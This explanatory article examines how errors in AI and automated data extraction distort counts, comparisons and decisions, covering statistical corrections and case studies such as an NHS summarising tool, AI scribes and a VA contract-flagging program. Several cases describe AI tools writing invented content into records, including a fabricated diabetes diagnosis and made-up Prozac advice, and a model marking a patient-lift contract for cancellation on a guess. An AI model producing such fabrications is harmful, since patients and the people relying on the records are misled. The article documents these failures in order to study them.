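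Numbers in published studies are difficult to extract when a paper reports several versions of them. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found that 25.4% of cost extractions were incorrect, nearly twice the overall error rate, and they attribute this to inconsistent reporting. A paper might give a cost per patient or per month, and for all care or only for cancer care. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* also reports lower accuracy for numbers than for text such as country or drug name. Sample sizes can be easier, since papers usually state them prominently and with little ambiguity. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, two people checked 1,075 fields and found that the AI extracted 96.7% of sample sizes correctly, compared with 92.8% of all fields.

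### When the reference standard is wrong

Independent errors in the reference make an AI look worse than it is, just as errors in benchmark answer keys do. In Tübingen, 7.5% of the reference fields needed changing. If an AI is wrong in 5% of fields and the reference is independently wrong in 7.5%, the measured error rate is 12.1%, as long as the two never give the same wrong value.

But the same confusing note can mislead both the AI and the person. If they write down the same wrong value, the researchers score it as correct. In general, if the AI's error rate is *a*, the reference's is *r*, both are wrong in a share *b* of fields, and both have the same wrong value in a share *s*, the measured error rate is

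*a* + *r* − *b* − *s*

For 1,000 fields, that gives:

| | No shared errors | 30 shared errors | 50 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is wrong | 46 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the reference is wrong | 71 | 45 | 25 |
| Both wrong, different values | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same value | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Fields scored as AI errors | 121 | 65 | 25 |
| True AI errors | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The same AI could therefore have a measured error rate of 2.5% or 12.1%. In the last column, every field counted as an error is one that the AI extracted correctly.

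A model sometimes makes errors on the same items as human reviewers or another model. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, at least one of two human reviewers also made an error in four of the model's eight failures. In the knee surgery study, at least one of the two models fell short of a fully correct answer in 69 fields, and both did in 45 of them.

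Having experts review the disagreements only partly fixes the problem. After the main analysis in Basel, two senior oncologists re-examined the disputed answers and overturned the reference in 16 of the 64 on spread and 14 of the 64 on treatment response. These changes reversed one of the study's main findings. On treatment response, gpt-oss-120b had missed the researchers' target of coming within five percentage points of human accuracy, but it met the target against the revised reference.

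This revision could only lower the model's measured error rate, though. As with Goh and Mueller's corrected answer keys, the revision missed any mistakes that the model and the reference shared. In the middle column of the table above, a perfect review of the disagreements would put the AI's error rate at 2%, but the true rate is 5%.

The human scores in Basel also leave out mistakes that both coders made. On a yes/no field, one of the two coders is wrong whenever they disagree, and the method counts both as right whenever they agree. Their measured average error rate is therefore half of their disagreement rate. The coders disagreed on 3.4% of the questions about spread, and their measured error rate was 1.6%.

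When human abstractors leave a field blank, the AI's answer for it may still be wrong. The Tübingen researchers looked at 24 patients for whom staff had left the date of the first fitness score blank and the model had returned a date. The notes contained the date in 23 of these cases, and Nachbar and colleagues present these as values that the model found and people missed. But according to their table, the model's date was correct in only 14 cases. It gave a wrong date in eight, a placeholder from 1901 in one, and a date that wasn't in the note in another. A registry that accepted all 24 dates would add nine wrong ones that look plausible.

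### What "as good as humans" means

Even with a perfect reference, similar accuracy can hide opposite kinds of error, as it did with missed and invented contract clauses. The Basel study shows this well, because only 193 of its 2,634 questions about spread had "yes" as the right answer. Working back from the published accuracy and precision gives these approximate counts:

| | Accuracy | Missed (of 193) | Wrongly reported | Total recorded |
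|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human coder | 98.4% | 17 | 27 | 203 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.6% | 49 | 15 | 159 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.7% | 14 | 98 | 277 |
| Answering "no" every time | 92.7% | 193 | 0 | 0 |

Both models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama, passed the study's test of being no more than five points worse than human coders. A program that always answered "no" would have narrowly failed, at 5.7 points worse. The human coders' errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. gpt-oss-120b missed a quarter of the sites to which cancer had spread, and Llama was wrong about more than a third of the sites it reported. A hospital looking for patients to re-examine might accept Llama's false positives but would be unwise to accept gpt-oss-120b's omissions.

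An average error rate across fields can hide a similar problem. If a system fills in 20 fields and gets the same one wrong in every record, its error rate is 5%, but that field is useless. The Tübingen results partly fit this pattern, with some dates nearly always wrong and other fields always right. One of the fields that were always right was the name of the study site, which was the same for every patient.

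Repetition also makes errors harder to notice. Suppose ten abstractors split 10,000 records evenly, and one of them always enters the biopsy date when the rules call for the date of the first clinical diagnosis. At most 1,000 records are wrong, and a supervisor who compares the abstractors may notice the difference. If a single AI makes the same error, it can affect all 10,000 records, and the supervisor has no other abstractor's work to compare. Running the AI again won't help much. Chen and colleagues ran every question ten times, and models at the least random setting gave nearly identical answers each time, including the wrong ones.

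A large advantage of consistency is that errors are easier to fix. Chen and colleagues tested their questions on ten practice notes, found out why answers were wrong and added rules. After three to five rounds, every answer on those notes was right. Retraining a human abstractor doesn't correct the records they have already finished, but a hospital that discovers such an error in a model's answers can correct the instructions and process the whole archive again. Processing took 16 seconds a note in Tübingen.

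However, the fix may not work with a different model. Given the same questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed about 9% of the "yes" answers in the lung notes, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed about 20%.

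## How wrong entries change counts, comparisons and decisions

Suppose a lung clinic switches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the middle of a study. The newer model misses more of the "yes" answers, so the database shows about 12% fewer of them, not counting false positives. The patients have not changed, but someone who looks only at the totals would think they had become healthier.

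### Counts and flagged lists

For a yes/no field, the share of records that the database shows as "yes" is

observed share = *p*·Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)

*p* is the share of records whose true answer is "yes". Sensitivity (Se), or recall, is the share of those records that the system gets right. Specificity (Sp) is the share of true "no" records it gets right. The first term counts the correct "yes" entries and the second counts the false ones.

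Suppose a company has 10,000 contracts, 100 of them worth more than $5 million, and wants a list of those 100. The system reads all 100 correctly (Se = 1) but misreads 0.5% of the other 9,900 as worth more than $5 million (Sp = 0.995), which adds about 50 false entries. The observed share of contracts above $5 million is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1.5%, when the true share is 1%. About a third of the 150 contracts on the list do not belong there, although 99.5% of the entries in the database are right.

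The rarer the thing, the worse this gets. With the same error rates, the list would look like this:

| Contracts truly above the threshold | False entries | Share of the list that is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |

People mostly make such lists to find rare things, and then they act on them. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, an AI tool flagged contracts for possible cancellation. False entries are relatively easy to remove, because someone can reread 150 contracts in a reasonable time. Omissions are much harder to fix. If the system had also missed 10 of the 100 large contracts, someone would have to search the 9,860 it did not flag to find them.

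A total can be correct even when the list behind it is wrong. If a company has 100 large contracts and the system misses 50 of them but wrongly adds 50 others, the count is exactly right and half the list is wrong. The errors stop cancelling out when the true number changes. If the company later has 200 large contracts and the error rates stay the same, the database will show about 150, so the company will see growth of about 50% when the number has actually doubled. Constant error rates multiply any true difference between two years or two groups by sensitivity plus specificity minus one (Se + Sp − 1), which here is 0.495.

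With sums of money, a single error can matter more than all the others together. If the 10,000 contracts are worth $2 billion in total and the system records one contract for $1,480,000 as $1.48 billion, the total rises by 74%, which somebody would probably notice. If the system records the same contract as $1,480, the total falls by 0.07%, a change nobody would notice.

### Random errors usually weaken a relation

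Analysts also use extracted data to study how one thing relates to another, such as whether suppliers with longer payment terms deliver late more often. They usually use regression, which fits a line to the data. The slope of the line is the change in the outcome (late deliveries) for each extra unit of the explanatory variable (days in the payment term).

Random errors in the explanatory variable tend to flatten the line. Some of the contracts with the longest recorded terms are there only because the system misread them. Their suppliers deliver like ordinary suppliers, so they pull the average at that end of the line back towards the middle, and the same happens at the other end. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, give the formula for the textbook case, in which the errors average zero and are unrelated to anything else:

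estimated slope = true slope × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*η*))

*X* is the true value, *η* is the error, and Var is the variance, a measure of how widely values are spread. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the true values, the slope shrinks by 20%.

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) use simulated data in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* to show how errors affect an estimated slope. The true slope was 0.50, and they estimated it at 0.49 from clean data and at 0.29 after adding random errors. When they instead added one to every value, the estimate stayed at 0.49. An error that is identical in every record can therefore distort an average without changing a comparison.

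Errors usually weaken the estimated slope, but Canen and Enamorado point out that they can also make it too large if they are related to other causes of the outcome.

### Errors that differ between groups can reverse it

Random errors mostly hide real differences, but errors that are more common in one group can create false ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, work out the effect when the errors are in the outcome. Their subject is AI models that stand in for people in surveys, but the algebra is the same for extraction. If *Z* is the explanatory variable and *ε* is the extracted outcome minus the true one, the slope shifts by

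Cov(*Z*, *ε*) / Var(*Z*)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. When *Z* marks two groups as 0 and 1, the shift is the average error in group 1 minus the average error in group 0. Errors that average zero over the whole database can therefore still shift the comparison.

Suppose a company compares the payment terms of large and small suppliers. One in five contracts with large suppliers has an amendment that extends the term from 45 to 60 days, but the system reads only the original contract. The database therefore understates large suppliers' terms by three days on average, while small suppliers' terms are recorded correctly. If large suppliers' terms are actually two days longer on average, the database will show them as one day shorter. If the two groups have equal numbers of contracts, this happens with 90% of the entries correct.

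In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a similar problem in medicine with 10,000 patients, half taking a new antibiotic and half an older drug. Three simulated AI readers recorded from the notes whether each patient had a bad reaction. The first made random mistakes, and the other two missed reactions mainly in one group. The reaction rates below are approximate and follow from the design of the simulation. The last column shows the estimated effect of the new drug on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no effect.

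| | Entries right | Reactions, new drug | Reactions, older drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True records | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 15% of entries flipped at random | 85% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the older one | About 94% | 37.5% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the older one | About 94% | 48.5% | 21% | 1.43 |

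Of the three readers, the least accurate gave the estimate closest to the truth. The other two were equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it is and the other made it look more dangerous. A buyer comparing those two on accuracy alone would see no difference.

Statistical margins of error do not reflect this, because they cover only chance variation. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which AI labels were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time.

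It is hard to say how often real extraction errors are more common in one of the groups being compared, but there are signs that this happens. The test on company filings described earlier found more errors for larger companies, so a comparison of large and small companies using that data would have this problem.

### What happened when researchers reran real studies

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with each set of AI labels. One example is the hypothesis that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements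 than Labour ones. They counted an AI result as wrong if it didn't match the human one on whether there was a statistically significant difference, or on the direction of that difference.

| | GPT-4o (best) | Llama 3.2 1B (worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
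| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Better models missed fewer real differences but were hardly less likely to find false ones. For several models and tasks, the AI's errors also led to more wrong conclusions than random errors would have at the same accuracy, which suggests that the errors differed between the groups.

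Higher accuracy made wrong conclusions less common on average but did not rule them out. On one task, a set-up with an F1 score of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time, and on another, a score of 0.93 was accompanied by wrong conclusions 50% of the time. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the difference's size was within 10% of the human estimate in only 2.7% of cases.

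These rates are probably too pessimistic for contracts and invoices. Judging ideology is much harder than copying a date, and the risk ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some ideology tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer in at most 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. A result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it also counts as a wrong conclusion, and errors were most common near that threshold. However, the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which should have made the tasks easier.

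For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, Baumann and colleagues also found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant one, which a dishonest analyst could choose to report. An honest analyst who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most sensible-looking result also risks reporting a false difference.

Yang and Wang reran two published studies with eight models each. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American elementary schools, in which trained graders had scored the pupils' essays. The original effect on social studies essays was 0.44. With AI scores it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model, but was always positive and statistically significant. The scores from gpt-oss-120b agreed best with those of the human graders, but Gemma 3 27B, whose scores agreed only moderately, came closest to the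 original effect.

The second study was about economic news on Russian state television. The original researchers had found that reports were about 24 percentage points more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good news than with bad. Some models reproduced this result, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed it. Gemma and gpt-oss-120b disagreed on half of the news fragments, so they evidently used different criteria for attributing news to an official. A company that ran only one of these two models would get a clear but possibly wrong answer, and would miss the problem that running both would reveal at once.

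Changing the model can have this effect even if the new model is just as accurate. Yang and Wang compared leading models on a multiple-choice test of reasoning and knowledge. Even the models that scored above 60% disagreed with one another on 16% to 38% of the questions.

A coding error can do as much damage as a misreading. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), Nixon, Wright and colleagues had eight open models prepare data from a long-running survey of people in England. The models wrote programs to recode survey answers rather than extracting information from documents. Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model that produced any usable output, coded some missing incomes as "1" instead of "−1", which presumably made them count as real incomes. The program ran without a warning and the data looked normal. The table shows the effect on two comparisons of income at age 32, with 95% confidence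 intervals in brackets.

| Difference in income at age 32 | Correct data | Ministral's data |
|---|---|---|
| In paid work at 19, compared with others | −£38.64 (−64.2 to −12.2) | +£10.60 (−14.8 to 36.0) |
| White, compared with Black African | £54.2 (−6.04 to 114) | £165 (106 to 224) |

The first coefficient changed sign, but its new interval includes zero, so a careful analyst would report no clear difference. The second error is arguably worse, because it turned an uncertain difference into a large and apparently well-established one. The same two comparisons for body mass index were exactly right because they did not use income. Gemma 4 31B, the best model, matched the correct results in all six regressions, so this example shows what a silent error can do but not how often it happens.

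### Correcting an average with a checked sample

An organization can repair a biased average without finding every error. It has people establish the true values for a random sample of records and then calculates

corrected average = average of all extracted values + average of (true − extracted) in the sample

Survey statisticians have long used this method. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regression slopes and other quantities, and the paper's title is now the method's usual name.

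In the example of 10,000 contracts, the extracted rate is 1.5%. Suppose the company checks 1,000 contracts and finds that the system flagged 17 as worth more than $5 million, that only 13 are, and that it missed none. The net overcount is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 1.5% − 0.4% = 1.1%. The true rate, which the company doesn't know, is 1.0%.

The company could also ignore the AI and use the sample alone, which gives 13 in 1,000, or 1.3%. But the corrected figure is more precise. For an average over *n* checked records, the 95% margin of error is roughly

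1.96 × √(variance / *n*)

The margin of error for the sample alone depends on the variance of the true values and is about 0.7 percentage points. The margin for the corrected figure depends on the variance of the errors, because the company has an extracted value for every contract and is unsure only about the correction. There are fewer errors than large contracts, so this margin is smaller, at about 0.4 points. The company would have to check about 3,200 contracts to get the same precision without the AI.

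Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how accurate the AI is or what kind of errors it makes. In its basic form it does assume that:

- the checked and unchecked records come from the same population;
- nobody has used these records to train the model;
- the checked values are true.

Each of these can fail in practice. A company might check only the contracts that are easiest to find. It might also adjust its prompt until the system gets the sample right, and then the sample will have a lower error rate than the rest of the archive. The practice notes on which Chen and colleagues reached a perfect score would be useless as a sample for this reason. Checkers also make mistakes. If they overlook two of the four false entries in the example, the corrected rate is 1.3% instead of 1.1%.

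Design-based supervised learning, a closely related method, relaxes the first assumption. Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that the researcher must control how records enter the sample and know each record's chance of selection. These chances must be above zero but don't have to be equal. A company could check all 150 flagged contracts and one in twenty of the others, as long as it gives each of the others it checks twenty times the weight of a flagged contract. This method also needs true values for the checked records and assumes nothing about the AI's errors. According to Fang and colleagues, the method's software can correct errors in explanatory variables as well as outcomes, while the Python package for prediction-powered inference handles only outcomes.

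The gain depends on how accurate the extraction is. If the AI is inaccurate, its errors can vary more than the true values, and the original form of prediction-powered inference is then less precise than the checked sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the AI's values less weight when they are less informative. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 AI predictions of them. The result was only as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. Extraction should benefit more, because a date in a document is easier to predict than a person's moral choice.

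Baumann and colleagues tried design-based supervised learning and a similar method on their hypotheses. Both greatly reduced false differences, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. With labels that poor, the correction is very uncertain. Using 1,000 human labels alone brought the overall risk of a wrong conclusion down to about 20%, which on average was better than any method that used the AI labels.

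### Correction without checked records

True values can be expensive or impossible to get. In August 2026, two groups proposed ways to do without them by making assumptions about the AI's errors instead of checking a sample.

Egami and Shin use three or more AI readings of the same item, for example from different models. If the models make their errors independently, the pattern of agreement shows how often each is wrong. Three models that each get 5% of yes/no answers wrong would all agree on about 86% of the records (0.95³ + 0.05³). Egami and Shin work backwards from the observed agreement to the error rates, then use those rates to correct the analysis.

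The same documents are often difficult for different models, so it is unrealistic to assume that their errors are fully independent. Egami and Shin assume only that errors are independent among records with the same true answer and the same observed features, such as length and writing style, and they offer tests of this assumption. But in the payment terms example, if the amendment is in another folder, all three models will give the same wrong answer, 45 days, and nothing in the text they read will show that anything is missing.

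Canen and Enamorado's method is for explanatory variables that summarize a lot of material, such as the tone of a newspaper. They split the material at random and measure the same quantity separately in each part. Call the two measurements *A* and *B*. If their errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome *Y*, then

true slope = Cov(*Y*, *B*) / Cov(*A*, *B*)

The errors drop out because *A* and *B* have only the true value in common. Canen and Enamorado applied this correction to a study of over half a million speeches in the German parliament. The study had found that speeches with language more typical of women received fewer reactions. For most outcomes, the corrected effect was 50% to 100% larger than the original.

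This method is of little use for most database fields. A contract usually has one renewal clause, so there is nothing to split. The method also removes only random error. Canen and Enamorado assume that the errors average zero for any given input, which is not true of a model that always copies the notice period from the wrong clause.

### Wrong records stay wrong

After the correction, the company estimates that about 110 of its contracts are worth more than $5 million. Its list still has 150 entries, and the company cannot tell from the calculation which 40 to remove.

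Hullman and colleagues describe a variant that changes individual values by subtracting the expected error from each one before averaging. Its simplest form would give every contract on the list a value of about 0.73 instead of 1. These values add up to 110, but each contract is either above the threshold or not, and the company still cannot tell which ones are above it.

A corrected average is therefore enough for some decisions, but not for those that depend on a single record. A finance department estimating how many large contracts to budget for can work with 1.1%, but the buyer of the valves needs the notice deadline for one particular contract. Similarly, a cancer registry can publish an accurate average time from diagnosis to treatment while one patient's record still has the wrong date, and a doctor who opens that record will see the error.

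## Documented failures in working systems

Inspectors, journalists, lawyers and patients have traced strange letters and bad decisions back to silent errors in the records behind them. Some of the systems that produced these errors use language models, and others use older software with fixed rules.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to an eye screening that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) offers every year to people with diabetes. He had never had diabetes and assumed the invitation was an administrative mistake. The next day he happened to have a routine blood test, and the nurse asked about the diagnosis. They looked through his record together and found summaries by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that summarizes incoming documents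 and suggests medical codes for them.

The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's entry from around that time didn't mention tonsillitis. It described type 2 diabetes and chest pain that was likely angina from heart disease, and it listed drugs and doses. It gave the hospital as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City". The name and address look like sample text, so Annie probably invented the record instead of misreading a real letter. Checking the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals would have caught the error.

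The practice had a person check Annie's work. Matthew Noble, a doctor who responded for the NHS, told Nolan that a staff member had spotted the mistakes and begun correcting them, but got distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off human error. Another NHS worker thought such slips were fairly inevitable if the AI's summaries were that inaccurate. Nolan gives no figure for how often staff have to correct Annie's summaries, so it is hard to judge whether the error was a one-off. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

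### AI notes of consultations

An AI scribe transcribes a conversation between a patient and a clinician and writes a summary for the patient's record. Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, looked into scribes after patients complained that the tools were causing errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people chose to send in. Several of the people who sent stories had noticed errors that the health professional had missed. One, who works in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually got it corrected, but the staff called it a typo.

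The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which follows a report in the Guardian from August 2026, gives more detailed examples from Healthwatch:

| What the test or the clinician reported | What the AI scribe wrote |
|---|---|
| "Null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage | Demyelination |
| A prescription for one drug | A different drug with a similar name |
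| An instruction to ask for more migraine medication | Nothing |
| Nothing about Prozac | Advice to continue taking Prozac |

The Prozac advice was plainly invented, but the first two examples fit The Next Web's argument that no invented fact misled anyone in these cases and that the scribes only got real sentences slightly wrong.

A scribe's notes are harder to check than data extracted from a contract, because the source is a conversation. Unless someone keeps the recording, only the people who were in the room can tell whether the note is right. If the clinician approves it after a quick glance, only the patient is left to catch an error, and the patient may not know that a scribe was used. In the poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but Healthwatch also heard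 from patients who found out only afterwards that a scribe had been used.

Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes or doctors make more errors in notes, and one person found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* is an August 2025 online survey of 1,003 British family doctors, 141 of whom used a scribe. Of these users, 45 (32%) reported errors often or always, and for 20 of them the errors had significant or critical implications. Most users still thought the scribe saved them time. The survey counts doctors rather than notes, so it doesn't give an error rate, and it can include only the errors that doctors noticed.

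### Blood pressure readings for disability claims

Inspectors in the United States have checked random samples of extracted records against their sources. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays veterans monthly compensation for disabilities from their military service. In December 2021, its benefits branch, the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), began using software on claims from veterans seeking a higher disability rating, and so more money, for high blood pressure. The software used OCR to help search medical records for blood pressure readings and drugs, and listed them on a summary sheet. An employee then decided the claim.

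For *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), inspectors from the VA's independent Office of Inspector General compared the sheets for 60 of the first 183 claims with the original records. They found duplicate, wrong or missing evidence on 28 of the 60 sheets. In the first sample, 11 of 30 sheets were deficient. VBA managers told the inspectors that they had improved the search and encouraged them to look at later claims. In the second sample, 17 of 30 sheets were deficient. With samples this small, the increase could be chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

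One sheet included a reading dated 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959, an error that a comparison with his date of birth would have caught. The same sheet listed oxygen levels as blood pressure readings, which is easier to miss because the numbers can look alike. A healthy oxygen level of 97%, for example, could be mistaken for a diastolic pressure (the lower of the two blood pressure figures) of 97, which is high.

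Omissions could also change a decision. In one case the sheet showed two readings, one of them high enough for a larger payment, but left out a third reading in the records from the same day, which was too low. The rules require the employee to go by the predominant reading, and only one of the three was high enough. The employee granted the increase anyway, apparently after looking only at the sheet. Each sheet carried a warning that employees had to check other sources. Employees told the inspectors that they might rely on the sheet alone despite the warning. They also said it was less helpful than expected because they had to verify everything on it.

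VBA had run its own review of 167 of the 183 claims, including most of those in the inspectors' first sample, and reported that the sheets were 100% accurate. When the inspectors asked about the difference, VBA managers could not explain it, but suggested that the reviewers might not have been the right people to assess automation. VBA later wrote that the reviewers had noticed deficiencies and passed them on, but that it had then checked only whether the software's logic was at fault. Since it wasn't, VBA reported 100% accuracy. The figure therefore measured whether the software worked as designed, not whether the sheets matched the veterans' records.

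VBA replaced this review with one by a contractor, who checked 37 sheets and found errors on every one. The inspectors' rate was 47%, so the contractor probably defined errors more strictly. By then, in January 2023, VBA had expanded the automation to 56 more types of disability and to eight regional offices.

The inspectors also found that 16 of the 60 decisions (27%) were wrong, and they mainly blamed VBA's guidance. In December 2021 a manager had emailed the Boise office that one blood pressure reading was enough to decide a claim if it fitted the other evidence and the patient had not been in distress. VBA's manual called for three readings in a disability examination. The department's lawyers later advised that the law permits a decision based on one reading, but its medical staff advised that one isn't enough, and VBA settled on three. When it then reviewed 35 automated claims that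 employees had decided on a single reading, 27 needed correction. Accurate summary sheets would not have prevented those errors, because the employees were following the wrong rule.

VBA agreed to improve the software and its guidance. It refused to connect its checks of the sheets with its checks of the decisions, saying there was "no direct link" between them. The claim with the missing third reading suggests there is a link, although VA OIG does not count how many of the 16 wrong decisions resulted from errors in the sheets. VBA's ordinary quality checks had covered only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. A sample of three would contain no errors about 39% of the time even if 27% of all decisions were wrong.

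The project did look successful in terms of speed. VBA reported that automated claims took 25.1 days on average, compared with 61.3 days for the traditional process. A VBA manager acknowledged that some of that gain may have come from giving the automated claims priority.

### Survivors' payments without a human decision

VBA also automates payments to the families of veterans who died of a condition linked to their service, without needing an employee. The software extracts data from death certificates and application forms, applies fixed rules, grants the payment and writes the letter to the survivor. It passes any claim it cannot grant under the rules to an employee and never refuses one itself, so a survivor who receives a letter from the software has little reason to question the letter.

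VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of roughly 8,100 payments that the software granted between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported most of the payments, but nearly all of the decisions or letters had at least one legal or procedural defect. Most of these defects were unrelated to reading documents.

| Defect | Estimated number of decisions | Could a misread document explain it? |
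|---|---|---|
| Decision or letter did not list the evidence as the law requires | At least 8,000 | Unlikely |
| Explanation shorter than the manual required | At least 7,900 | Unlikely |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favor | At least 7,000 | Unlikely |
| Internal summary listed disabilities in the wrong order | About 6,500 | Unlikely |
| Wrong payment | At least 190 | Sometimes |

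The first four defects come from how the software wrote its documents. For example, most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, although the software had presumably used other documents to establish that the claimant was the surviving spouse.

Extraction errors might have caused some of the payment errors. In some cases the software granted a payment for a death that was unrelated to military service, used the wrong start date, or didn't verify that the claimant was eligible. In others it failed to add money for a caregiver. A misread certificate could cause some of these errors, but so could a badly written rule. VA OIG does not separate the two, so the number of wrong payments caused by extraction errors is unknown.

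The minimum of 190 wrong payments, or 2%, is also cautious. The inspectors found nine payment errors in their sample, which gives a best estimate of 418, or about 5% of all decisions. They published the lower end of the range because nine cases are too few for a precise estimate. For the same reason, they put the improper payments at no less than $2.7 million, although their best estimate was $6.7 million. Both sums include underpayments and overpayments.

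VBA's quality checklist for automated claims covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules, and whether the decision to grant was right. Unlike the checklist for employees' work, it did not cover whether the letter contained everything the law requires. VBA argued that the longer checklist exists to catch variation between people, and that software has no such variation. This is a reasonable argument for checking fewer letters, but not for leaving out part of the check. A defect in the software's standard text goes into every letter, so reading one carefully would have been enough to find it.

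In April 2020, a VBA analyst reported in the department's defect-tracking system that the decisions listed only the death certificate. VBA closed the report the same month without changing anything, because it considered the letter and decision sufficient together. Inspectors later found similar errors in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

In March 2025, VBA staff agreed with the inspectors' findings on the missing evidence. That same month, the department removed its manual's requirement for a longer explanation, which resolved one defect without changing the software. In its formal reply a year later, VBA maintained that the automated decisions complied with all legal requirements, but it promised a revised checklist and fuller letters on a new platform.

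Congress may not have known that these payments had no human involvement. A 2022 law required the department to explain how its plans for new technology would reflect a set of principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". According to VA OIG, the department's plan did not mention that some survivors' payments were fully automated. VBA's lawyers regard the principles as aspirational rather than binding.

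### Contracts worth $34 million each

A language model made a much cruder error with the same department's contracts. In early 2025 the Trump administration gave agencies 30 days to review all their contracts. Sahil Lavingia was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. On his second day, Lavingia wrote a program to find contracts that the VA could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts it had flagged, and published its findings in June 2025.

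The program used older OpenAI models in two steps. A model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract that could be canceled. In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words.

The model recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the program sometimes had an outdated version of a contract, and that the model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. Neither problem explains why the same figure came up so often. A format check would accept $34 million because it is a normal value for a large contract, but anyone who sorted the column would have noticed 1,100 identical values. There was no need to extract the values,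 because the correct ones were available in public databases such as USASpending.

Lavingia acknowledged the errors and told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected the values. He added that nobody canceled a contract without human review, and the department described several rounds of review by its own experts. These accounts may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them because the department has released too little about its decisions.

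The effect of the wrong values is unclear. The program flagged more than 2,000 of the department's 76,000 contracts, and even a low error rate across that many contracts could put many wrong entries on the list. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had canceled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department reported canceling nearly 600 contracts in total. Nobody outside the department knows how many of these it would have canceled without the list, or whether an inflated value influenced any of the decisions.

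The values probably had little influence on which contracts the program flagged. Nearly all of the model's stated reasons concerned whether the service was "direct patient care", and about a third of them included the claim that VA staff could do the work themselves. The larger problem was that the model had to judge this from a few pages, with little information about how the department works. Wrong values could still have misled people who read the list.

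A program can turn a visible failure into a silent one by continuing after an extraction fails. In one case, the model returned "not found" for every field in a contract, but the program ran the second step anyway. The model then assumed that the contract was for administrative support and marked it for cancellation. The contract was actually for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients.

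### Missing documents in fraud cases

A legal example involves keyword search rather than AI. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), a British prosecutor, used software called Autonomy Introspect to search huge collections of documents for evidence, including material it might have to disclose to the defense. Hickman & Rose (2024), a law firm that defended people in these cases, says the software missed some words with punctuation in or next to them. A search for a person's name would not find it in an email address or at the end of a sentence. As with other omissions, the results looked normal.

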